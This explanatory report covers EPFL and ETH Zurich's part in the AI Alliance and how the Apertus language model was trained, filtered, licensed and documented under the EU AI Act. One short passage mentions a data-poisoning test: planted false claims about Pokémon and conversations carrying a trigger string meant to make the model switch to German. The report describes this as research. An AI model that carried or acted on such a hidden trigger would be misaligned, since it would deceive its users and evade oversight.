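# EPFL, ETH Zurich and the AI Alliance: the open AI commitment and the Apertus model

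## What EPFL and ETH Zurich promised, and their part in the AI Alliance since

EPFL, in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich are Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. In December 2023 both became founding members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and public agencies that IBM and Meta launched to support open AI development. In the same week the two universities announced their own research programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, a large language model (a system that learns from a very large body of text to predict and write language). EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which ETH Zurich runs in Lugano, released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, code and data preparation pipeline. To judge that release against the promises of 2023, readers need to know what the universities promised and whether they did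 so as Alliance members or independently.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, but its developer does not disclose the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the data or the means to rebuild it. An outsider with only the weights cannot reliably check whether the developer trained the model on pirated books, private records, or questions from the tests later used to evaluate it.

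In 2023 AI developers disagreed about whether to release model weights. Weiss (2023) reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, for Fortune, that OpenAI, Google and Amazon withheld theirs, citing competition and safety. Opponents of release feared misuse of powerful models. Supporters replied that openness speeds up innovation and lets outsiders inspect the technology.

The meaning of "open" was also in dispute. Meta called its downloadable model Llama 2 open source, a claim researchers called "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", according to Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*. When Lazzaro asked how the Alliance defined "open", Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, declined to define it and proposed a working group to sort out different levels of openness. EPFL and ETH Zurich had joined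 a group for open AI that had not settled what the word meant. In March 2025, in a comment to the US government, the AI Alliance (2025) still considered it too early for a formal definition. In that comment, it used "open" for models whose weights are public under a licence that permits research and commercial use, even if their training data is secret.

### The launch of the Alliance

The AI Alliance listed 57 organisations, including IBM and Meta, in its announcement of 5 December 2023. The list also included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the start-ups Hugging Face and Stability AI, the US space agency NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and nearly twenty universities. Lazzaro noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were absent.

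The Alliance gave itself six aims:

- to develop benchmarks and evaluation tools, with a catalogue of vetted tools for safety and security;
- to advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), including multilingual and scientific ones;
- to widen the choice of AI chips by improving the software they depend on;
- to support AI skills and exploratory research, especially at universities;
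- to inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation";
- to start initiatives and hold events that encourage open and safe development.

Member-led working groups were to take up these topics, and a governing board and a technical oversight committee were to set standards for the projects. None of these bodies existed on launch day. Darío Gil, head of IBM's research lab, told Weiss that the founders were still working out the governance and that this might lead to an external non-profit. Lazzaro reported that members would launch projects and run them autonomously, and that others could join if they wished.

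The announcement places no obligations on individual members. The Alliance as a whole "plans to start or enhance projects", but the text sets no deadline or budget and does not require members to release anything, so a university could honour its membership without ever publishing a model. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that shared tools and knowledge would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not".

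EPFL added a commitment in its own name. Marcel Salathé and Pascal Frossard, the co-directors of the EPFL AI Center, wrote that EPFL "is committed to the open, transparent, and safe development of AI". They added that EPFL aimed to make progress in AI ethical, efficient and beneficial to all through collaborations like the Alliance. They mentioned no model, licence or dataset, so the promise is hard to break or verify.

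ETH Zurich promised less. It is listed as a member, but nobody gave a statement on its behalf. The ETH professor Martin Vechev is quoted, but he welcomed the Alliance on behalf of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, as its scientific director.

### The Swiss AI Initiative

On 4 December, one day before the launch, the two universities had made a more substantial promise (Swiss Times, *Swiss initiative aims to make AI more transparent*, 2023). The EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), posted the following March, describes it more fully. EPFL and ETH Zurich undertook to train new large language models on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models). They planned to use ten million GPU hours over twelve months, equivalent to running all 10,000 GPUs for about six weeks.

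The reasons were partly political. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science should lead in this field "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations", and spoke of Switzerland's digital sovereignty. The text mentions the universities' membership of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, but not the AI Alliance, which both joined the next day.

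Jan Hesthaven, EPFL's provost, set a standard for judging the result: "Everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained". He applied the same standard to the data and to how the models reach their results. The two English versions of this pledge differ on the data. In the universities' text, people must be able to understand "the sort of data used", while in The Swiss Times they must know which data the developers used to train the models. A general description, such as the amounts of web text and computer code, would satisfy the first wording, but the second requires the actual sources.

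The EPFL statement and the Swiss AI text together yield six promises that a reader can check against Apertus:

1. The universities explain how they trained the model, fully enough for an outsider to follow.
2. They disclose the training data, by kind on the weaker wording and by source on the stricter one.
3. They release the model as open source, so that others can use and change it.
4. The model meets legal and ethical criteria, though the text does not specify which.
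5. Companies, small ones included, and public services can put it to use directly.
6. It works in several languages.

Two other phrases are hard to check. EPFL used the word "safe" without giving a test or threshold for it. Hesthaven demanded that everyone understand how a model reaches its results, but publication cannot achieve this, because even researchers with all of a large model's weights and data can still explain only part of its behaviour.

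Later statements first qualified the promise, then strengthened it. ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs the initiative, with 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 from the ETH Board, the body that oversees both universities. They announced then that researchers would open-source their models "whenever possible", which allowed for exceptions. Before the release of Apertus, GGBA, the investment agency for western Switzerland, reported in *Switzerland to release fully open large language model trained on national supercomputer* that source code, weights and training data would all be publicly available. This went well beyond anything the Alliance asked of its members.

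### Seats, working groups and events

It is unclear whether the two universities are still active members of the Alliance. No announcement of a departure has come to light. In June 2026 the Alliance counted more than 200 organisations in 29 countries but did not list them. In November 2026 the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together* listed partners and networks including Swisscom, Google, Stanford and several international university networks, but not the AI Alliance. Since the centre's directors had given the 2023 statement, the omission suggests that the tie is loose at most.

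ETH Zurich came closest to a formal role. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) split into two non-profit bodies, a research and education lab and an association for technology and advocacy. An unnamed representative of ETH Zurich was to join the lab's board. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" above the names of ETH Zurich and Meta. By August the Alliance had removed both entries, and in late November the page still listed nobody from ETH Zurich, EPFL or Meta on the board. Someone may have held the seat briefly between two versions of the page, but no record of it has turned up. A steering committee of 20 member organisations also oversees the projects, but the 2025 announcement does not name the organisations.

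It is no clearer what part EPFL and ETH Zurich played in the working groups. The AI Alliance named no participants when it set up the first two, on safety tools and on policy advocacy. After a year the Alliance had 93 active projects, according to TechRadar's *Knowledge and community*, but there is no record that EPFL or ETH Zurich led any of them.

Records of a few events survive. ETH Zurich's AI Ethics and Policy Network co-hosted a roundtable on open-source AI with the AI Alliance, which published the recommendations in *Harnessing open-source AI for Europe's digital future*. This is the only joint activity on record that either university helped host. The Alliance also held a meetup in Lausanne, probably in the week of the Applied Machine Learning Days of 2025, since a Meetup listing for that week includes one of the same talks. The main speakers on that listing came from IBM's Zurich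 laboratory and a physics institute in Trieste.

The universities put more visible effort into their own events. In February 2026 EPFL hosted the second summit for builders of open-source language models, which the Swiss AI Initiative organised (Swiss AI Initiative, *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*). Researchers from EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS and the American institute Ai2 led the closing discussion on how to make global collaboration on open models work, a topic close to the Alliance's second aim (EPFL AI Center, *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*, 2026). A month earlier the two universities had agreed, through the Swiss National AI Institute, to develop open-source foundation models with Stanford (Stanford HAI, 2026).

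### The Alliance's positions on regulation

The Alliance has lobbied steadily against restrictions on open-weight models, mostly in the United States. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on whether to regulate such models. The Alliance answered that rules should rest on evidence of marginal risk, as the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises. Marginal risk is the extra harm a public model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. The department concluded that the government should monitor the risks but not restrict the weights for now, and the Alliance welcomed the finding.

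It took a harder line on two state bills. The AI Alliance supported a veto of California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, because the bill would burden open-source development. In 2025 the Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act. It argued that developers who publish weights cannot control what others do with them, so liability for those uses would in effect block the release of the most capable open models in the state. The argument has force, but the other side is worried because developers can no longer stop misuse once the weights are public. In its March 2025 comment, the Alliance also asked Washington not to impose export controls on open models. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, it asked California for incentives to share weights, research data and evaluation methods.

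Neither EPFL nor ETH Zurich signed any of these statements. The letter on SB 1047 was written on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance" but carries only the group's name. According to a footnote, the 2025 comment does not represent the views of any particular member. Universities can still be held responsible for such positions. When the Alliance ran advertisements against the RAISE Act in November 2025, The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* named nine of the group's university members, all of them American. The fee-based association now handles advocacy, whereas the seat the Alliance reserved for ETH Zurich was on the research lab's board. The lobbying would suit any publisher of downloadable models, including EPFL and ETH Zurich, but there is no evidence that either took part.

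### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, a plan to train a large open model jointly across many institutions and countries. Its scientific adviser is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly worked at Meta. Each partner takes a copy of a shared base model, trains it further on its own data and machines, and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central team reviews these changes and merges them into the base model, which then goes back to the partners for the next round. Partners may also build derivative models that they own outright.

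The first trial in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* ended on 1 September 2026 with mixed results. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any training data. Merging their updates half as often, for the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had faster hardware than its Australian partner, finished early and took in only a couple of the partner's updates. Extra training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at frontier scale from summer 2027, if it finds the computing power, data and money.

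No Swiss institution is among the named partners, who are:

- BharatGen, India's national AI effort;
- Monash University in Australia;
- Stony Brook University in New York;
- the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic;
- OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA, which are joining for the second stage.

The only Swiss contribution on record is a talk at the planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, where Antoine Bosselut, an EPFL professor and one of the leaders of Apertus, presented the model as an example of national AI development. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists practical lessons: a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model, it must manage expectations, and its data and evaluation pipelines have to last for the second and third models as well.

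Tapestry also departs from the Swiss pledge in how it handles data. Its partners may train on material they never share, because Tapestry is designed to let them keep control of it. The Alliance could publish the weights and code of such a model, but outsiders could not inspect all of its training data, so it would not meet the stricter wording of Hesthaven's standard. Apertus came from a separate effort with different rules. The Alliance's workshop report describes it as a Swiss project, and the EPFL AI Center places its development within the Swiss AI Initiative. Neither credits the Alliance with any part in building it.

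## How Apertus's training data was chosen, filtered and disclosed

Apertus came out on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The universities trained both on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not English.

### Where the text came from

Apertus was trained in two parts. In pretraining, which uses nearly all the data, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), names the source of the data at each step.

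Most of the pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. The team used versions that others had already cleaned, mainly FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. Classifiers (small models that grade each page) then picked out pages rich in knowledge. For 20 widely used languages, the team kept the best third of the pages, and later only the best tenth. The other languages had too little text to filter this way, so the team sampled their pages at random. The team also added mathematical web pages and StarCoder, a collection of computer code under permissive licences.

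The mixture changed over five stages, with the best material last, when the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights.

| Stage | Trillions of tokens (70B model) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | Broad selection of educational English pages, FineWeb-2, code, some mathematics |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | Stricter selection of English pages |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | More mathematics |
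| 4 | 12 to 13.5 | English from DCLM-Edu, another educational selection from Common Crawl; best tenth of pages in the 20 languages |
| 5 | 13.5 to 15 | Wikipedia, translated texts, the better code, examples of instructions |

The 8B model skipped the second stage. Both models then trained on another 225 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. About a tenth of those tokens came from scanned public-domain books published after 1900.

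The team collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions, parliamentary records and web pages, but left them out of pretraining to keep it neutral. The team did add about 46,000 examples in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, in post-training.

### The opt-out filter

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages they may collect. Common Crawl obeys the file when it visits, but a page it copied in 2015 stays in the archive even if the site has since blocked AI crawlers. Many sites have done so, and *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that blocking rose quickly from mid-2023.

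The Apertus team applied recent opt-outs to older web crawls. It selected the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and fetched the robots.txt file, as of January 2025, for every site still online. If the file blocked all crawlers or any one of eleven AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. FineWeb-Edu, the main English source of the first training stage, shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion.

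Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus's training data "permissive content". For code, this means the licence allows reuse, but for web text it means only that the site did not block AI crawlers. Few of the people who wrote those pages gave explicit permission.

The filter has gaps even as an opt-out. The team treated a site's pages as usable if the site had no robots.txt file or was offline in January 2025. It did not check domains outside the two top-million lists. The data still includes sites that blocked crawlers after January 2025 and sites that forbid AI training only in their terms of service.

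Copies are a harder problem. Each site's owner controls its robots.txt file, so a newspaper cannot opt out copies of its articles on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that share a run of 50 tokens with pages from the New York Times, which blocks AI crawlers. Such documents made up 0.354% of the corpus before filtering and 0.267% after it, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

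The same researchers measured how the filter affects model quality. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites and one without. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5% and the one trained without them averaged 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference (42.6%). The filtered model was weaker on facts from tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified claims. In a second experiment, they continued training models that had learned from filtered data, this time with some blocked sites added back. Adding medical sites made a noticeable difference to the models' medical knowledge.

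This is encouraging but weak evidence about a model the size of Apertus. Both models scored about 20% on one test with five possible answers, which is what guessing would give, so that test could not show a gap between them. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus.

### Personal data and toxic text

To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. It did not search for names, home addresses or phone numbers. It also did not search code or mathematics, because the search patterns produce too many false matches there.

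The team trained classifiers to detect toxic text in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. It then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. The other 1,800 or so languages had no such filter. Much of the English web text also skipped this filter, because the team exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, reasoning that text selected for educational content was already clean. These two collections supplied nearly all the general English web text in the first, fourth and fifth stages.

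### The Goldfish loss

Copyrighted and private text remains in the corpus after all these filters, so the team also tried to stop the model from memorising it, that is, from learning to reproduce passages word for word. A language model normally learns by predicting every token of its training text. The Goldfish loss, a method from 2024, skips a few of them:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

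θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is the i-th token, and P is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is masked, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary training loss. A masked token still serves as context for later tokens, but the model is not trained to predict it.

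Apertus masks one token in 50, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the whole run. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten masked ones, and the model has to guess all ten to recite it. If it had an even chance on each, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts (½ to the power of 10). The real odds vary because context makes some tokens easy to guess.

The method works only if the same tokens are masked in every copy of a passage; otherwise the model would be trained on tokens in one copy that were masked in another. The software therefore computes a number from the last 50 tokens, uses it to look up a value in a fixed table of random values between 0 and 1, and masks the token if that value is below 1/50. The same 50 tokens always give the same result.

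In smaller trials, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored about as well with the Goldfish loss as without it. The largest still memorised slightly more as repetitions increased.

### Testing for memorisation

To test the full-size models, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in the pretraining data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. They then gave each model the opening of a passage, between 50 and 5,000 tokens long, and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, which measures the share of the original that the output reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. An exact copy scores 1, and unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18.

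Both models scored about 0.18, however often they had seen a passage. The peer-reviewed version of *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) reports a highest average of 0.194 for any combination of repetitions and opening length. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they often fell into repetitive loops, which would score low even if the model had memorised the passage. The team therefore repeated the test on the 70B model with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The text became as varied as the originals, but the scores did not rise.

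Despite the good averages, 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or more. All were from famous texts, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times elsewhere in the corpus in slightly different versions. The mask depends on the preceding 50 tokens, so even a different line break can change which tokens are hidden. A token hidden in one version can then be visible in another, which allows the model to learn the whole passage. The researchers also saw signs that the model retained text from early in training better, though the early and late passages may have differed in difficulty.

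The test used old books as a stand-in for copyrighted ones. The texts most at risk are those that many websites copy with small changes. Modern examples would include song lyrics and news agency reports. The opt-out filter is also weakest on republished text, so both safeguards can miss the same texts. Schlag (2026), the technical lead of Apertus, told an audience in May 2026 that the model involves "no illegal data; no memorisation". The claim of no memorisation is stronger than the team's own results support.

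To study data poisoning, the team also planted false statements about Pokémon and conversations meant to make the model answer in German whenever a certain string of characters appears. The team published these texts.

### Post-training data

The post-training data includes about four million examples of instructions and answers. The team accepted only datasets licensed for redistribution and commercial use. It also removed examples that resemble questions in the tests it planned to use, including hundreds of test problems that appeared in translation.

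To test how the licence rule affected performance, the researchers fine-tuned a partly trained 8B model on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, with and without the data that had unsuitable licences. Removing that data lowered the average score across all 13 measures from 0.466 to 0.435, or by about 6.7%. The 2025 report said the average fell from 0.443 to 0.417, but those figures came from the last column of the table, which shows a single test of social bias. Hernández-Cano and colleagues corrected the error in 2026.

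Nearly all of the loss is in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, which counts twice in the average. The MMLU score fell from 0.538 to 0.391 under ordinary scoring and from 0.513 to 0.253, about the level of random guessing, under strict scoring. The 2025 text quotes the strict scores without labelling them as strict. Since the same model scores much higher under the looser method, part of the drop probably comes from the wording of its answers rather than from lost knowledge. Without the two MMLU columns, the average is 0.455 before the filter and 0.456 after it, so the filter lowered scores far less broadly than the overall average suggests.

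The origin of the data is harder to trace in the last training step, where the model learns which answers to prefer. The team collected about 450,000 prompts and had two Llama models from Meta and three Qwen models from Alibaba answer them. Apertus also wrote ten answers to each prompt. A Llama-based model scored the answers to ordinary questions. For controversial questions, a Qwen model judged how well each answer followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that the team wrote for Apertus. The training used one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer per prompt.

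Meta and Alibaba do not disclose what they trained Llama and Qwen on, so an outsider can trace the behaviour of the finished Apertus chatbot back to those models but no further. This limit does not affect the base models, which the universities released separately, without any post-training.

The borrowed models have different licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 allows developers to train other models on the outputs, but requires those models' names to begin with "Llama". Apertus's name does not, and it is unclear whether Meta would insist on this requirement. The largest Qwen model's licence requires a notice in the documentation, while the two Qwen 3 models are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition.

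### What an outsider can download or rebuild

For the first version of Apertus, anyone can download:

- the weights of both sizes, before and after post-training, with intermediate versions from the training run;
- the code for preparing the data, for pretraining and post-training, and for the tests;
- the instruction examples used in post-training;
- the toxicity classifiers and the planted texts;
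- the saved robots.txt files and lists of blocked domains, with a tag for each FineWeb document that marks whether its site allows AI training.

The Swiss AI Initiative has not released the filtered pretraining corpus. It says restrictions on distributing the data prevent it from uploading the filtered web text, so it offers the tags instead. To rebuild the corpus, an outsider has to download the original collections from their publishers, discard the documents with a negative tag, and run the team's scripts for personal data, toxicity and masking. This takes hundreds of terabytes of storage and is possible only while the publishers keep the same versions online.

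EPFL's *Apertus*, the release announcement, called the training data "openly accessible and fully documented". The second part is true of pretraining, where the report names every source and gives most of the amounts. This meets the stricter wording of the 2023 pledge, which asks for the actual sources. Only the materials used to build the training data are openly accessible. The OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an entry in an independent rating of how open AI models are, also describes the base model's training data as released, but the links cited as evidence lead to the tags, not the text.

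There is no record that anyone has rebuilt the whole corpus. The closest attempt is *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a full-text search index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens. A publisher could use such an index to check whether a particular article is in the data. The code belongs to a laboratory at a university in Valais that also contributed to Apertus, so the index was not an outside audit. There has been little interest in the multilingual tags. The Swiss AI Initiative's *robots-txt* download page showed 32 downloads for them, compared with about 5,000 for the FineWeb-Edu tags.

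### Apertus 1.5

On 24 July 2026 the universities released Apertus 1.5, which also accepts images and audio and can reason step by step before answering. They built it by training the first version's 8B model on 4 trillion more tokens and its 70B model on 2 trillion more.

The developers have so far disclosed less about the new data than they did in 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, promises open data and "full training details" but does not list the image, audio or reasoning datasets. It also says the developers respected opt-outs "where possible", a qualification missing from the announcement of the first version. It links to documentation for the EU AI Act, but the Act requires only a summary of the training data.

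Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, announced the launch in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), which described the datasets and recipes as open to inspection. It said the training pipelines and intermediate versions would follow in a technical report due "in the coming weeks". Four months later, in late November, the latest news on the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus website did not mention such a report, and it is unclear whether it has appeared elsewhere. Without it, outsiders cannot check the images and audio in the way that the first version lets them check text.

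## The licence, the terms of use and the law

Both versions of Apertus carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, study, change, share and sell the model, even inside a closed commercial product. People who pass it on must include a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they changed. Contributors grant users a licence to any of their patents that the work relies on, but a user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that licence. The developers give no warranty and accept almost no liability for damage.

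### What the licence covers

The Apertus weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative, stressed at the first release that this licence allows educational and commercial use. CSCS (2026) named the same licence for version 1.5. The intermediate versions of the first model are in the same repository as its final weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues promise permissive licences for the code, data scripts and test suites, but do not name a single licence that covers all three.

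The training datasets stay under the terms their compilers chose. For version 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 18 large datasets with their licences, including image and audio collections that the model card leaves out. Most of these licences require little more than credit. They generally cover the compiler's own work, not the rights of the people whose text, pictures or voices the datasets contain. GigaSpeech, a speech collection under Apache 2.0, includes audio from podcasts and YouTube, and its compilers could not waive the rights of everyone who made those recordings.

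The institute says it excluded data under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to publish the result on the same terms. Yet it lists one audio collection, People's Speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence. The institute says the team used only the compliant parts of two other collections with mixed licences, but does not say this about People's Speech.

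### The use policy

To download the version 1.5 weights from Hugging Face, users must accept an acceptable use policy as well as the Apache 2.0 licence, and share their email address and username with the Swiss AI Initiative. The page for the first version's 70B base model shows no such step, but a policy has existed since that release. The first edition, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), contains several terms that Apache 2.0 lacks.

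Under one of the terms, users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a publisher sued ETH Zurich because a company's Apertus chatbot had reproduced an article, the company would have to cover ETH Zurich's legal costs and any damages. Apache 2.0 has a much narrower rule, under which only people who offer their own customers a warranty or similar cover must protect the other contributors from claims resulting from that cover.

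The policy also makes each user an "independent controller" of personal data, meaning that the user decides how and why to process the data and is legally responsible for it. If a hospital runs Apertus and the model produces false statements about a patient, the hospital is responsible for handling that data lawfully.

The last addition concerns people who ask the universities to delete their data. One person's details are hard to remove from a trained model, so the institute promised to regularly publish a filter for the model's output. The filter would be a file of hash values, short codes computed from pieces of text. A user's software would compute codes from the model's answers in the same way and remove any text that matches. The file would not list names openly, but an ordinary hash matches only exact text, so a different spelling would get through.

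The institute has not supplied this filter on either version's download page. The first version's model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, states that none is available and advises users to check back regularly. For version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative instead tries to act on deletion requests by updating the filters in its data pipeline, and it plans to release new weights at least twice a year. Users should switch to the new weights every six months.

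A stricter data filter is only a partial remedy, because it keeps a person's details out of future training text but does not erase what the model has already learned. Version 1.5 builds on the first version's weights, so any personal details retained in those weights could carry over. People who already have the old weights can also keep using and sharing them under Apache 2.0.

Participants on the Open Source Initiative's forum debated whether the policy is compatible with the licence. One called the indemnity a possible additional restriction. Participants also raised a loophole: someone who accepts the policy can pass the unmodified model on under Apache 2.0, and the recipients then have to comply only with that licence. The policy may still bind whoever passed the model on. One participant questioned why a policy should require users to obey data protection law, since the law applies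 to them anyway. There is no record of a reply from the Apertus team.

The loophole argument is plausible, because Apache 2.0 expressly allows redistribution and does not require recipients to sign anything else. If it holds, the indemnity protects the universities mainly against users who download directly from them. Those users include the small companies and public offices that the universities said in 2023 they wanted to serve. They may hesitate over a clause that does not limit how much they could owe.

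### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to change it and to share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer has to release three things:

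- the weights, under terms that preserve these freedoms;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get all the public data.

The developer does not have to publish the data itself, so withholding the filtered corpus, as the universities did, does not disqualify Apertus. The first version comes close to meeting all three requirements. Its report names the sources, its scripts show the filtering, and the European Open Source AI Index lists its licence as approved by the Open Source Initiative.

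The use policy is the main obstacle to meeting the definition. It requires users to promise to cover the universities' legal costs, so they are not quite free to use the model under Apache 2.0 alone. The forum participants did not settle whether this requirement breaks the definition, and the Open Source Initiative does not appear to have formally assessed Apertus.

Version 1.5 also fell short on code at its release, and will until the team publishes the updated pipelines for pretraining text and post-training data. In the July 2026 summary, the Swiss National AI Institute described these pipelines as "soon to come", though it linked to the code for preparing images and audio.

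### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but the universities offer Apertus for commercial use too. SAIG explains in a guide to the Act's duties that, under the Commission's working test, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Both sizes of Apertus exceed the training threshold.

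Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two if the weights and the information on architecture and usage are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the summary requirement.

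The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". Their providers must provide all the documentation, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus model, this gives

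6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the network and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. This is about 7% more than the rule of thumb gives, because the rule leaves out some operations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. Both figures are about two thirds of the threshold.

The threshold applies to cumulative training. Version 1.5 of the 70B model has been trained on 17 trillion tokens, which at the report's rate is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the same model on about 5 trillion more tokens would take it past 10²⁵. An increase of this size is realistic, since the 8B model received 4 trillion extra tokens for version 1.5 alone. If the 70B model crossed the threshold, the universities would have to notify the Commission, and they would lose the exemption unless they persuaded it that the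 model poses no systemic risk.

The exemption also depends on the licence, which must allow people to access, use, change and distribute the model. Apache 2.0 clearly qualifies, but it is less certain whether a regulator would accept it combined with an indemnity and compulsory registration. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but the open-source exemption removes this duty too. The Swiss National AI Institute named no representative in its 2026 summary.

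### How the universities met the EU rules

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus came out. Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, is now investigating whether providers have published proper summaries. Providers without a proper summary risk fines.

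The universities published a summary of the training content for each version. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that such summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Its method grades a summary on transparency (whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether the people affected can find and understand it).

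The first Apertus summary scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the best results in the initial study by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab took off points for a vague description of the content and for not stating which EU languages the data covers.

The second summary initially scored much lower. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it 54% and 61%, mainly because the institute had answered "yes" when asked whether it used crawlers but provided no details. The lab has since raised the grades to B+ and A+.

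| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| IBM, Granite 4.2 | no summary found | no summary found |

The universities have thus told the public more about their data than either company that launched the AI Alliance. The AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four IBM Granite models that, by its preliminary analysis, need them. The grades measure how well a provider fills in the form, so a provider that collected its data unlawfully could still get an A by describing it perfectly.

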